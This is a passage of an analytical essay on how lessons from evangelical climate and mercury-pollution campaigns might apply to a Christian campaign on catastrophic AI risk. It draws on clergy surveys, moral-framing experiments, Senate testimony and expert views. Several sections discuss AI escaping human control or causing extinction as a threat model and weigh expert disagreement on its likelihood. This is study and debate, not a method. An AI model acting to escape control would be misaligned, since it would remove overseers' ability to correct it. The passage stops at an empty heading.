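If churchgoers lack permission to speak, their own clergy are in the best position to give it. *Most Christian American religious leaders silently believe in climate change* (Syropoulos and Sparkman, 2025) reports, using data from the National Survey of Religious Leaders, that nearly 90 percent of clergy accept at least to some degree that humans are changing the climate. Yet about half had never discussed it with their congregations, and only a quarter had mentioned it more than once or twice.

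The researchers then asked 987 Christians to estimate how many religious leaders believe in human-caused climate change. The estimates were far too low in every tradition, as these figures from Catholic Climate Covenant's *Climate Comms Webinar 2026* (2026) show.

| Tradition | Leaders who accept a human role | Churchgoers' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal and moderate Christians | 96% | 51% |
| Roman Catholics | 94% | 52% |
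| Black Protestants | 89% | 50% |
| Evangelicals and fundamentalists | 82% | 40% |

The evangelical figure of 82 percent is surprising, because Religion News Service reports from the same survey that 78 percent of white evangelical clergy reject the idea that human actions are a major cause of climate change. Both numbers can be right because Syropoulos and Sparkman count people as believing in human-caused climate change even if they see only a minor human role. The two groups are not identical, but if 82 percent accept some human role and about 22 percent accept a major one, around 60 percent think the role is minor. A churchgoer who took "human-caused" to mean "mainly human-caused" and guessed 40 percent therefore overestimated how many evangelical clergy agree.

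Baptist News Global compared the clergy survey with PRRI's and found white evangelical clergy more likely than their congregants to deny that humans cause climate change. This weakens the idea of a silent majority in white evangelical churches, and campaigners might gain nothing if these clergy spoke up. A campaign would have more agreement to reveal among Catholics and Black Protestants, whose clergy mostly accept that humans play a major role.

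In the last part of the study, Syropoulos and Sparkman ran an experiment with another 959 Christians. They told about half the participants how many leaders accept human-caused climate change, nationally and in the participant's own denomination. This group became more likely to think that other members of their church believed in climate change and were open to discussing it. They were also more likely to see climate action as consistent with their church's values, and to see voting for politicians who oppose it as inconsistent with those values.

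But participants became more comfortable talking about climate change only in some liberal and moderate congregations, Syropoulos told ASU News in *Majority of American religious leaders silently believe in climate change* (2025). Evangelicals, the group campaigners most needed to reach, did not show that gain. Participants also learned their leaders' views from researchers in a brief survey, not from a pastor. In *Research shows that a majority of Christian religious leaders accept the reality*, Syropoulos and Sparkman say the next step is to study what happens when leaders speak directly to their congregations. They found that people whose leaders talk about climate change are more willing to discuss it and to attend climate events, but these people may have chosen churches that already shared their views.

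It is also unclear why the clergy are silent. Boston College's *Climate silence* found that silence was common whether or not leaders saw a political difference between themselves and their congregations, although the researchers had expected it mainly where congregations were more conservative than their leaders. Some leaders may think the subject unimportant, as many of their members do. An AI campaign could try the same experiment, but it would first need to know what clergy think about catastrophic AI risk. Lifeway Research asked pastors about errors and bias in ministry tools, not about catastrophic risk.

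### Christians who could speak about AI

A Christian messenger on AI risk would ideally have technical standing, a following among ordinary churchgoers and a clear public view on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. On climate, Houghton had the technical standing and a clear public view, but he relied on the followings of Cizik, Stott and Warren to reach churchgoers.

Theologians and ethicists are the easiest to find, especially among Catholics. Brian Patrick Green directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center and belongs to a Vatican working group on AI. He has said that outsiders should defer to the people building the technology, telling Christian (2026), for *Experts*, in September 2026 that those closest to AI know best what it can do, so "their judgment should be very respected". Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI, and Michael Baggot,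 a priest and bioethicist in Rome, have similar authority on moral questions. Bishops and journalists consult such people, but few parishioners are likely to know their names. Because none of them is an AI researcher, they can explain why a catastrophe would matter to Christians but must rely on others to judge whether one is likely.

Christian computer scientists would be closer to Houghton and Hayhoe. Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded affective computing, the study of machines that recognize and respond to emotion, and has spoken publicly about her conversion to Christianity. Derek Schuurman teaches computer science at Calvin University, a Reformed Christian institution in Michigan, and writes about how Christians should design and use technology. Both could explain an AI system to a church audience with authority. But neither is known for warning of extinction,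 and campaigners cannot assume that either would do so.

Matthew Harvey Sanders, who is harder to classify, runs Longbeard, the company behind Magisterium AI, a chatbot trained on Catholic teaching. He told Christian that the recent calls for a slowdown were "reasonable" and "overdue". He knows the technology from building a business on it, and Catholics already use his product, so he can credibly show that a person can like AI and still want it to slow down.

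Russell Moore has the largest following of the pastors and editors in this group. He once led the Southern Baptist Convention's policy office and now writes for Christianity Today. In *A New Era of AI Is Here*, Moore (2024) warned that the church was not ready for what was coming. By September 2026 he was writing about the danger itself, in *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (Moore 2026). In the subtitle, he asks why no one cares that the heads of the leading companies agree their systems are almost beyond human control. Moore has no technical standing, but he doesn't need much because he is asking readers to take other people's warnings seriously. A bigger problem is that he is a well-known evangelical critic of Donald Trump, and many of the Republican evangelicals a campaign would want to reach have already stopped listening to him.

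### What Christian scientists told Evangelicals Now

A churchgoer would have heard the same thing about climate from Houghton, Hayhoe or Moerman, but Christian experts give varying answers about AI. In September 2026, the British newspaper Evangelicals Now asked five Christians, most of them scientists, about the threat of an AI takeover. A researcher at Anthropic had just estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade, and 70 members of the British Parliament had called for a law and an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence.

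Gavin Merrifield, general secretary of Christians in Science, was "a little cynical" about AI companies that became cautious just as their investments and share prices looked shaky, but he still thought AI "potentially endangers much." John Wyatt thought the risk of human extinction was overblown but believed AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems.

David Watts, a biophysicist and materials scientist, went furthest, calling the belief that superintelligence is inevitable a myth that comes from a materialist worldview. He also argued that machines could replace humanity only through robots, that robots, unlike people, need electricity, and that superintelligent robots would probably split into factions and destroy one another.

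This argument is weak against the risk described earlier. An AI system would not need to replace people with robots to kill them, since someone could use it to make a biological weapon. Humanity lived without electricity for millennia, but in far smaller numbers than today. A war between superintelligent factions would also be dangerous for the people living among them. But Watts is both a scientist and a Christian, so a churchgoer who followed the rule "trust the expert who shares your faith" would have no way to know that his argument is poor.

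David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister at Durham University, emphasized human sin. He compared AI to the Tower of Babel, the biblical story of people who build a tower to make a name for themselves. He saw hype both in companies that promise utopia and in politicians and media who fear Armageddon. "It seems to me that we need to tread carefully," he said. Mike Jackson, a Baptist minister who calls himself an "AI ethics translator", also cited Babel, but drew hope from the story because God's plans for humanity continue afterward.

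None of the five endorsed the extinction warnings, but all of them saw some danger in AI, and they agreed that Christians should not simply reject it. A journalist chose these five, so they may not be representative of Christian scientists, and biophysics and astrophysics are very different fields from machine learning. But Houghton's usefulness depended on his ability to report what his whole field had concluded. Campaigners who recruit Christian scientists to speak about AI may find that some of them tell churches not to worry about extinction.

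### Warnings from inside the AI companies

The loudest warnings about AI come from experts who work, or used to work, at the companies building it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk urged a slowdown. According to Christian, nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development.

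Some Christian writers treat these people as witnesses. *What are the odds you should worry about AI?* (Monte, 2026), an opinion piece for a Baptist news site, opens with Jacob Coxon, who resigned that month after three years of research at two of the companies. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade but are building it anyway. Monte adds that another insider had noticed that more senior people seem more afraid.

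Such witnesses have technical standing that most clergy lack, but they also have interests of their own. Merrifield suspected that the companies' caution had to do with their share prices. A company might also warn about its product because the warning makes the product sound powerful, or because strict rules would burden smaller competitors. But Merrifield also pointed out that people outside the companies have been calling for caution for years. His suspicion is a good reason to doubt the companies' motives, but it does little to discredit the warning, which did not begin with them. Someone who resigns over the danger, as Coxon did, is also harder to accuse of having a commercial motive.

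The insiders' conduct is a separate difficulty. Monte observes that heads of AI companies signed a 2023 statement ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, then went back to work the next morning. A churchgoer might reasonably conclude that they do not mean it. But each company may believe its rivals would carry on without it, which would explain why the employees asked for an international effort instead of promising to stop alone.

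Houghton told Henderson that energy companies had paid for a professional misinformation campaign since 1992, so believers could see that the companies with money at stake were denying the danger of climate change. With AI, some of the people with the most money at stake are raising the alarm, so suspicion of big business can lead a listener to dismiss the warning instead of the denial.

If Doug Hayhoe is right that an evangelical sponsor can vouch for an outside expert, a church or Christian college might lend its credibility to a former AI researcher by inviting them to speak, much as the Oxford conference did for the IPCC's scientists. Moore's column does something similar in print. A former employee would probably be a better guest than a chief executive, because the audience could ask why the executive had not stopped building AI.

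### Consensus on climate and disagreement on AI

The two cases differ most in what the experts believe. By 2006 Houghton could cite the IPCC and a joint statement by the national science academies of the G8 countries, China, India and Brazil. In 2007 the IPCC called the evidence for warming "unequivocal" and said human activity was very likely to blame. Hayhoe and Moerman have been able to tell churches that nearly everyone who studies the climate agrees.

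The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is, so nobody can truthfully tell a church that experts agree about AI risk. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer was a 5 percent chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of such an outcome. AI has advanced enormously since then, so their estimates may well have changed.

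Most of these researchers don't expect AI to kill everyone, but half put the odds of extinction at 5 percent or more. A campaigner who tells a congregation that experts expect extinction is therefore wrong, and so is a pastor who says that only cranks worry about it.

Climate science was not always so settled, either. Folger recounts that in 1995 the IPCC's delegates haggled for more than an hour over one sentence, which said only that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on climate." The scientists' refusal to overstate their case impressed Cizik. An AI expert who told a church that the field is divided, and then explained why the danger still seemed worth acting on, might be more persuasive than one who claimed a consensus.

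The argument for acting despite the disagreement is that people take precautions against disasters they consider unlikely. Families insure houses that will probably never burn down. If the chance of extinction is 1 percent, the expected loss among 8 billion people is 80 million lives, not counting future generations. Monte makes the argument in religious terms, writing that Christians "count the cost" and that the shepherd in Jesus's parable leaves 99 sheep to look for one because one "is not a rounding error."

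This reasoning could justify precautions against almost any imagined disaster, since anyone can attach a small probability to an enormous one. Churches have heard many prophecies of doom that did not come true, as Monte acknowledges. So the argument works only if there is good reason to think the probability is not negligible, and listeners must again rely on experts for that. They must also weigh the drawbacks of caution, such as delayed medical advances.

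Merrifield, Wyatt and Wilkinson were all skeptical of the more dramatic warnings but saw reasons for care, so they might still accept a case for caution. A campaigner could ask them to support outside testing of powerful AI systems, or an agreement to slow their development, without first persuading them that extinction is likely.

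## Harm to the poor as the moral case

Churchgoers can accept that the planet is warming without seeing it as a Christian concern. Evangelical campaigners argued that it was one because warming would hurt the poor. As Phillips (2009) points out in *Getting into Hot Water*, concern for the poor was already an evangelical priority, so the campaigners had to show that carbon emissions fell under an existing value rather than teach a new one.

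### From an emission to a duty

The argument has four steps. Burning coal and oil warms the planet. Warming brings more droughts, floods and violent storms. Poor people suffer most from these because they live in the most exposed places and have the least money to cope. Christians must love their neighbors, so they must help cut emissions.

The Evangelical Climate Initiative's *Climate Change* (2006) predicted smaller harvests, above all in poor countries, followed by famine, refugees and violent conflict. It warned that climate change could kill millions of people before the century is over, and that most of the dead would be "our poorest global neighbors." Christianity Today's *The New Climate Coalition* (2006) quoted the warning about millions of deaths. *Climate Change* based the duty to act on the Golden Rule and Matthew 25, where Jesus counts whatever people do for "the least of these"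 as done for him. It concluded that Congress should cut carbon dioxide emissions across the whole economy, for example through cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit.

Jim Ball illustrated the argument in June 2007 with the story of Anna Nangolol, a teenager from a herding family in northwest Kenya, where rainfall had dropped by a quarter in 30 years and the goats and cattle were no longer multiplying. His testimony is printed in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *An Examination of the Views of Religious Organizations Regarding Global Warming* (2011). Ball argued that people had misunderstood what kind of problem warming was, calling it "the major relief and development problem of the 21st century" because it would worsen the hunger, water shortages and disease that evangelicals had already given billions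 of dollars to fight.

Because the moral case rested on harm to the poor, relief agencies mattered a great deal to the campaign. Richard Stearns, the president of World Vision's American branch, signed the 2006 statement, as did the heads of World Relief, Food for the Hungry and several similar agencies. They could speak about drought from their own staff's experience, and donors already trusted them. But all the signers spoke for themselves, so Stearns's signature did not commit World Vision. Institutional backing came later, when World Relief helped produce *Loving the Least of These* (Boorse 2022), the National Association of Evangelicals' report on climate and poverty, to which a World Vision executive also contributed.

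Christians in poor countries also spoke for themselves. David Kamchacha, who coordinated disaster rescue for the Evangelical Association of Malawi, told Christianity Today that Westerners describe climate change as a threat, but "in my country, it is not a threat—it is already happening." In July 2009 a coalition of Christian relief and advocacy organizations met in Kenya and issued its own declaration, blaming the crisis on a failure of stewardship.

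The 2006 statement did not mention that the victims of warming did little to cause it, a point that a secular campaigner would probably have put first. John Carr, who represented the US Catholic bishops at the same Senate hearing, said that the people least responsible for warming would suffer the most from it and "have the least capacity to cope or escape." This turns an argument about love into one about justice. A Christian who owes a Kenyan herder only love could discharge the duty by sending a check to World Vision, but one who is helping to cause the herder's drought also has to stop contributing to it. Ball came close to this argument when he told the senators that warming pollution invades its victims' property rights, which is a justice argument in terms that a conservative might like.

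### Experiments on moral framing

The Senate testimony doesn't show whether the argument changed any minds. Psychologists have studied the related question of whether an environmental message works better when it appeals to the audience's own values, which they call moral reframing. Most of this research starts from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In the United States, liberals put more weight on care and fairness than conservatives do, and less on loyalty, authority and purity. If that is right, an argument about harm to the poor is a bad way to reach conservatives.

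The best-known test is by Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes*. They first had coders rate 232 newspaper opinion pieces on the environment, which turned out to rely more on harm and care than on any other moral concern. They then recruited 308 people through Craigslist and randomly assigned each to read one of three texts. The first was about the harm people do to the environment, with pictures of tree stumps, a barren reef and drought-cracked land. The second was about contamination and the need to purify the environment, with pictures that included a person drinking dirty water. The third was a history of neckties. Among those who read about purity, the gap between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes largely disappeared.

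The result is less impressive than it sounds because the sample leaned liberal. Participants rated themselves an average of 3.06 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative). Feinberg and Willer's "more conservative" readers were one standard deviation above that average, at about 4.4, barely to the right of the midpoint. Few white evangelical congregations are that close to the center. The harm text also described damaged forests and reefs, not hungry people, so it did not test Ball's argument.

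Later results are mixed. Wolsko and colleagues (2016) wrote a message that asked readers to "take pride in the American tradition of performing one's civic duty." Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023) report in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?* that this message narrowed the political divide on climate attitudes, intentions to conserve and donations, compared with a message about harm and fairness. But in their own preregistered experiment, they gave 705 American adults either a message about loyalty, authority or purity or an ordinary environmental message with no moral slant. None of the three moral messages did more than the ordinary one to narrow the divide, either on intentions to conserve or on willingness to receive more information. The studies do not flatly contradict each other, because they used different comparison messages.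 Perhaps a harm message puts conservatives off and an ordinary one does not.

*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, the largest test, tried the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of them shifted several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points. Republicans and Democrats responded much alike, which is evidence against the theory that each party needs its own moral language. No message increased donations. According to an online summary of the study, the purity message raised concern the most, by about 2.5 points, and a message about scientific consensus reduced donations by about 4.

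These researchers recruited Americans in general, not evangelicals, so we can only guess how the poverty argument affects evangelicals. It may persuade them more than moral foundations theory implies. *Which Moral Foundations Predict Willingness to Make Lifestyle Changes*, an American survey, found that people who valued compassion and fairness were more willing to act on climate, even after adjusting for ideology. Conservative Christians who fund famine relief clearly have compassion for the poor.

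A more basic limit of one-off survey experiments is that participants read one message alone and answer questions minutes later. A churchgoer may hear a message from a pastor or friend, hear a reply on the radio that week, and have to decide a year later whether to call a senator about it. A 3-point effect could grow with repetition or fade within days. Most importantly, evangelicals in 2006 heard from opponents who cared about the same value and drew the opposite conclusion, which few participants in such experiments do.

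### The claim that climate policy hurts the poor

In July 2006 the Interfaith Stewardship Alliance, later the Cornwall Alliance, published a 24-page reply to the Evangelical Climate Initiative. The reply's title included the phrase "protection of the poor." *Evangelical Scholars Release Paper Challenging Science, Ethics, of Global Warming Policy* (von Buseck, 2006) reports that 130 people endorsed it. Calvin Beisner and his three co-authors argued in the reply that mandatory emissions cuts would keep the poor in poverty for decades or generations, "robbing them of the very tools they need to protect themselves from catastrophes."

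Their reasoning also has four steps. First, future warming will probably be moderate, and may even do more good than harm. Second, cutting emissions will hardly reduce warming. Third, making almost anything takes energy, so cuts that make energy more expensive also raise the price of food, clothing and shelter, which take up most of a poor family's budget. Fourth, rich countries cannot spend the same money on both cutting carbon and providing clean water or electricity for the poor. *Evangelical Leaders Say Carbon Dioxide Caps Would Harm Poor* (Knight 2006) quotes a passage saying that what poor countries need is higher incomes, freer trade and a dependable supply of cheap electricity.

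Both sides at the 2007 hearing used Kenyans as examples. Ball cited Anna Nangolol. James Inhofe, the committee's senior Republican, cited Kenyan farmers who stood to lose their livelihoods because a British supermarket planned to cut carbon emissions by no longer importing food from distant countries. Russell Moore, then a dean at a Southern Baptist seminary, quoted Beisner and asked how climate laws would affect electrification and sanitation in the poorest countries. Moore now urges Christians to take the AI companies' warnings seriously, so a person can evidently accept one alarm while doubting another.

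Ball and Carr had a decent reply to the worry that a cap would hurt the American poor: the effect depends on who gets the money from the permits. Suppose higher prices cost a poor family $400 a year and a rich family $1,000, and the government sells the permits and sends each family $700. The poor family ends up $300 better off. Ball cited a Congressional Budget Office analysis that favored this kind of payment, and Carr asked for much of the revenue to go to poor people at home and abroad. The Catholic bishops had conceded the worry in 2001, writing in the USCCB's *Global Climate Change* that climate action must not "put the poor at greater risk."

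For the poor overseas, the dispute depends mostly on how severe warming will be. If it is mild, Beisner is right that clean water is a better use of the money, but if it is severe, a village with a new well may still lose its harvest. The IPCC's findings make the mild forecast hard to defend. Poor countries do need far more energy than they have, though, and that part of the argument has lasted. Critics used it against the evangelical association's 2022 report, according to The Washington Times (2022). First Things' *What Catholics Should Think About Climate* argues that the church's special concern for the poor requires reliable, affordable energy and that renewables alone cannot supply it.

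The reply was also weak in practice because people who distrusted the federal government had to believe that Congress would collect an enormous sum and return it fairly. They could accept that higher energy bills hurt the poor without trusting Congress.

Phillips, who sided with the critics, observes that almost every evangelical statement on either side affirmed a duty to the poor. Because campaigners had appealed to a value their opponents shared, the two sides argued instead about climate science and economics, which citing Matthew 25 could not settle. Bishop Wellington Boone endorsed the call to action and later the critics' reply, and he could have done so without changing his mind about the poor.

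### Work, wages and wealth in the age of AI

Religious arguments about AI and the poor begin with lost work. In May 2025 two evangelical leaders, Samuel Rodriguez and Johnnie Moore (a public relations executive who had advised Donald Trump's first campaign), wrote to the president about AI. Perrigo, in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, quotes their warning that nearly all religious traditions caution against "a world where work is no longer necessary." This objection is distinct from a concern about poverty. Even if a government paid everyone who lost a job to AI, and nobody went hungry, Rodriguez and Moore would still object because they value work for more than the wage.

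The data laborers who help build AI systems are a closer parallel to Ball's Kenyan herders. Companies rely on these workers, often in poorer countries, to label the text and images that models learn from. Time magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour labeling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. The company that gains and the worker who suffers can both be identified, and the worker has little power to refuse. A preacher could explain this harm in a sermon without knowing how a language model works.

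The last strand concerns wealth and power. In *AI Innovation and Human Dignity*, a draft paper for an interfaith forum attached to the G20 group of large economies, Richardson (2026) quotes UN secretary-general António Guterres on the "perpetual instability" of a world divided into AI haves and have-nots. Richardson also describes the AI summit that India hosted in 2026, whose declaration put wider access to AI resources first among its seven aims. Richardson connects the declaration with Hindu principles of welfare and universal happiness.

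But this strand leads away from caution. People who object that a few firms own all the AI may want those firms to stop, or may want everyone else to have AI too. India's government and the interfaith forum mostly want wider access. On climate, Ball asked for fewer emissions on behalf of the poor, and reports like Kamchacha's from Malawi strengthened the case. On AI, a campaigner who wants to slow development and an Indian official who wants more of it can both claim to speak for the poor. Richardson's survey of faith perspectives has no separate entry for African churches, so it includes no AI counterpart to Kamchacha.

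### Whether the argument reaches catastrophe

The climate argument depends on a difference between the people who cause the harm and the people who suffer it. Everyday AI harms fit this pattern. When an executive replaces a call center with software, the shareholders gain and the workers lose their wages. But if AI kills everyone, the executive dies along with the workers, so concern for "the least of these" is an odd reason for a preacher to give for opposing extinction.

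One way to repair the argument is to focus on who chooses the gamble and who profits from it, instead of who dies. Suppose a company believes its next system has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone and will otherwise make its owners very rich. A Malawian farmer faces the same 5 percent risk as the owners but would get a far smaller share of the winnings and had no say in the decision. This is unjust even if the gamble pays off. The argument also fits Carr's complaint to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works that the poor are often missing from the debates that decide their future.

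I find two problems with this repair.

Most people in rich countries, such as a nurse in Ohio, have hardly more influence over an AI company than a poor farmer does. The objection to imposing AI risk on the poor is therefore about consent, though poverty strengthens it. Some poor people might also accept the risk. A mother whose child is dying of a disease that AI might cure could reasonably take a risk that a comfortable person would refuse, so a campaigner who claims to speak for the poor would have to ask them.

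The other way to repair the argument is to focus on catastrophes that kill many people but not everyone. If someone used AI to design a virus and started a pandemic, rich countries would probably get vaccines and hospital beds first, as relief workers would expect. Ball made the same point about Hurricane Katrina, which hit the poor hardest even in the United States, and Carr said that "we know from bitter experience who gets left behind in catastrophes." This is the closest match to the climate argument, and World Vision or World Relief could make it with authority because their staff know which clinics lack oxygen.

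The argument from harm to the poor covers only part of catastrophic AI risk, though, namely misuse and a loss of control that stops short of extinction. It may also lead listeners to the wrong remedy. A donor who hears that poor countries are unprepared for a pandemic may pay for clinics and vaccine stocks, which does good but doesn't limit what AI companies build.

### The claim that slowing AI hurts the poor

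Any campaign to slow AI on behalf of the poor should expect opponents to make a version of Beisner's argument. AI may lead to cures, teach children who have no teacher and make poor countries richer. If so, delaying it would also harm people, most of them poor. Unlike Beisner, someone making this argument does not have to deny the danger. They only need to argue that the benefits are likely and a catastrophe is unlikely.

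Rodriguez and Johnnie Moore tried to answer this objection in advance. They assured Trump that America must win the AI race, and they asked for the rapid development of tools that "help cure diseases and solve practical problems," opposing only "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control." This distinction is sensible, and it serves the same purpose as the rebate in Ball's reply, which is to keep the policy from hurting the people it is meant to help. But the same general-purpose system might be good at both biology and escaping control, in which case limiting the dangerous systems would delay some cures.

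The lives lost to a slowdown must then be weighed against the lives it would save. About 5 million children under five die each year, most of them in poor countries. Suppose that more advanced AI would save all of them, which is a very generous assumption to the critics of delay, and that a slowdown postpones this by a year. Then 5 million children die who would have lived. If the slowdown also lowers the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it saves 8 million of the world's 8 billion people on average. If it lowers the chance by only a hundredth of a point, it saves 800,000, and the critics are right. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and a slowdown could raise the risk if it merely let a more reckless company take the lead.

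Evangelicals could therefore disagree about the facts of AI risk, as they did about climate, even though they share a concern for the poor. Campaigners would do better to prepare for that dispute than to assume they can win it by being the first to mention the poor.

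## Harm to the unborn and to children as the moral case

Opposition to abortion is among the most important convictions in conservative evangelical politics. According to Inside Climate News' *‘Womb to Tomb’*, 73 percent of white evangelicals want abortion to be illegal in most or all cases. Some had long used the unborn as a reason to scorn environmentalists. In The Revealer's *To be Pro-life in an Age of Extinction*, a researcher who studied white evangelicals in Colorado recalls that they seldom mentioned the environment except to complain that people care more about animals than about unborn babies. In 2011, leaders of the Evangelical Environmental Network used concern for the unborn to support environmental regulation. They argued that mercury from coal-fired power plants injures children in the womb, so pro-life Christians should want the government to limit it.

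### From the power plant to the womb

Hescox (2020), in *The Testimony of the Rev. Mitchell C. Hescox*, explained to a House subcommittee how mercury from coal reaches unborn children. Burning coal releases mercury, which falls onto land and into lakes and rivers. Some of it turns into methylmercury, a highly toxic form that builds up as bigger fish eat smaller ones, until its concentration in fish is 10 to 100 million times that in the water. When a pregnant woman eats the fish, the methylmercury passes into her child's blood. The child cannot excrete it, and researchers have found twice as much mercury in umbilical cord blood as in the mothers' own. Because the child's brain is still developing, the mercury may lower the child's IQ.

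Mercury's harm to unborn children was much easier to explain than the link between American car exhaust and a drought in Kenya. Many listeners already knew part of the explanation because doctors were telling pregnant women to limit how much fish they ate.

The campaign's statistics were weaker than its biological claims. Hescox often said that one in six American babies was born with harmful levels of mercury. The figure came from blood tests done in 1999 and 2000. It counted babies with levels above a federal limit that includes a safety margin, so it did not mean that one in six had brain damage.

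### The campaign for the mercury rule

The Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants in March 2011 and issued the final rule, the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, that December. More than 100 evangelical pastors and leaders signed a statement against "the mercury poisoning of the unborn." According to a campaign release on the blog Southwest Virginia (2011), campaigners hand-delivered letters from evangelical leaders and the Catholic bishops to anti-abortion members of Congress. The bishops supported the final rule in USCCB's *Bishops Welcome New Mercury and Air Toxics Standards to Protect Human Life* (2011), saying that children "inside and outside the womb" are especially vulnerable to pollution.

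The advertising began in September with radio spots in the districts of Ed Whitfield, Fred Upton and Joe Barton, three senior Republicans on the House committee that oversees energy, according to The Christian Post's *Evangelicals*. A larger round followed in December. It cost $250,000 and ran television and radio spots in eight states, aimed at conservative senators, according to Mongabay's *Media campaign says mercury pollution a pro-life issue* (2011). MLive's *Christian environmental group says the EPA's new rule on mercury pollution is ...* (2011) reports that the campaigners also put up billboards in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Ohio and emailed nearly 10 million evangelicals and Catholics.

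The speaker in the advertisements was Tracey Bianchi, an evangelical pastor and mother from suburban Chicago. *Evangelicals, Catholics Back Mercury Limits* (Lobet, 2011) quotes the Tennessee version, in which Bianchi says that power plants "in our region" are threatening the unborn with permanent brain damage and that she is counting on Senator Lamar Alexander to defend the EPA. The World's *Conservative Christians lining up support for EPA rule on Mercury* (2013) notes that she read the same speech in several states with little changed except the senator's name. A viewer in Nashville therefore heard about "our region" from a pastor who lived near Chicago. She shared the audience's faith but had no following in Tennessee.

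Hescox defended the rule before the House on February 8, 2012, at a hearing that Whitfield chaired. Opponents mainly argued that the rule would change little, according to the transcript, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The American Energy Initiative, Part 15* (2012). Whitfield said that American power plants emitted 29 of the roughly 8,000 tons of mercury that enter the world's air each year, and that the rule would remove about 20 of them. Julie Goodman, a toxicologist, testified that the effect on mercury would be too small to measure. The EPA estimated total health benefits of up to $90 billion a year against costs of $9.6 billion, but almost all the benefits came from reducing fine particles, which damage the heart and lungs.

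Hescox replied that coal plants produced half of the mercury emitted by American sources. That matters more to a family eating fish from a lake near a plant than to one eating Pacific tuna. The rule was good, but the campaigners had chosen the most moving reason for it rather than the biggest.

### Whether "pro-life" covers pollution

Two days before the hearing, about 30 conservative leaders issued a joint statement accusing environmentalists of misusing the term "pro-life." The signers included Calvin Beisner of the Cornwall Alliance, Tony Perkins of the Family Research Council, Marjorie Dannenfelser of the Susan B. Anthony List and Richard Land of the Southern Baptist policy office. Juicy Ecumenism's *Protecting the Unborn and the Pro-Life Movement from a Misleading Environmentalist Tactic* (2012) reprints it in full.

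They proposed two tests for a pro-life issue. It must be a matter of life and death, not just of health, as pollution usually is, and it must involve an intention to kill innocent people. They argued that abortion and euthanasia pass both tests but mercury from power plants fails both, since it "does not kill infants" and nobody emits it in order to hurt them.

The signers also thought the campaign would confuse voters and divide the anti-abortion vote, because it had thanked politicians who always voted for abortion rights and rebuked others who always voted against them. Beisner added in *Pollution and the Death of Babies* that the Network was drawing activists into environmental causes with close ties to the population control movement, and through it to abortion.

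At the hearing, Representative John Shimkus of Illinois asked Hescox whether his group had officially endorsed any of 13 anti-abortion bills then before Congress. Hescox said it had not. Shimkus accused him of "masquerading," and Whitfield would not let Hescox respond. Later, when a Democrat gave him time, Hescox said that he was "first pro-life against abortion" and also pro-life against poverty and air pollution.

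A month later, Hescox (2012) replied more fully in *Pro-Life, Ensuring the Quality of Life*. He argued that whatever diminishes a baby's God-given gifts threatens the life God intended for that child. He quoted a video in which Focus on the Family, a conservative Christian organization, called being pro-life a worldview and not just a political issue. He expressed disappointment that one of the organization's vice presidents had signed the joint statement. He also condemned the signers' call for cost-benefit analysis as an attempt to put "dollar limits" on protecting life.

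Hescox's last point is hard to take seriously, because he had told the committee in February that every dollar spent on the rule would return five to ten dollars. On the main question, he has the better moral argument. A factory owner who knowingly poisons a child does wrong even without intending to hurt anyone, and the signers never denied this. But the signers have the better account of what "pro-life" means, since most Americans understand it to mean opposed to abortion. A group that uses the movement's name without endorsing any of its bills should expect the movement to object.

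The signers' first test also helps them less than it seems to, because fine particles kill people. Hescox made that argument in 2020, citing an estimate of 108,000 American deaths a year from air pollution. If the 2011 advertisements had been about particles, the signers would have had to rely on intention alone. Beisner was still relying on intention in 2024, when he told Inside Climate News that the label confuses intentional with unintentional harm, and that fossil fuels prolong far more lives than climate change ends.

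### Petitions for clean electricity

The Evangelical Environmental Network later used the same argument for a much larger demand. *Announcing The Pro-Life Clean Energy Campaign* (2016) promised to organize half a million pro-life Christians, and the Network later claimed more than 3 million participants. The petition, printed in *Pro-Life Clean Energy Campaign*, asks governors and other officials for entirely renewable electricity by 2030. It also asks them to defend people's freedom to make their own solar power without fees from "monopolistic utilities," which might appeal to conservatives who dislike both regulators and power companies.

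The petition doesn't mention climate change, but replacing a coal plant with a wind farm cuts carbon dioxide as well as mercury and particles. Someone who signed to protect babies was also supporting climate policy, whatever they thought about global warming.

More than 53,000 people signed in Ohio, and the Network sent their names to state lawmakers in July 2020. Kowalski, in *Can an evangelical group change Ohio lawmakers’ minds on clean energy?*, reports that a few lawmakers asked which signers lived in their districts. The campaigners also wanted to repeal a 2019 law that subsidized nuclear and coal plants. Within days of the petition's delivery, federal authorities arrested the speaker of the Ohio House over an alleged $60 million bribery scheme connected to that law. The governor then backed replacing the law, much more likely because of the arrests than the petition. One energy lawyer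 told Kowalski that lawmakers were unlikely to require fully clean electricity by 2030, though he thought the scandal would make them listen more.

### Effects on votes and opinion

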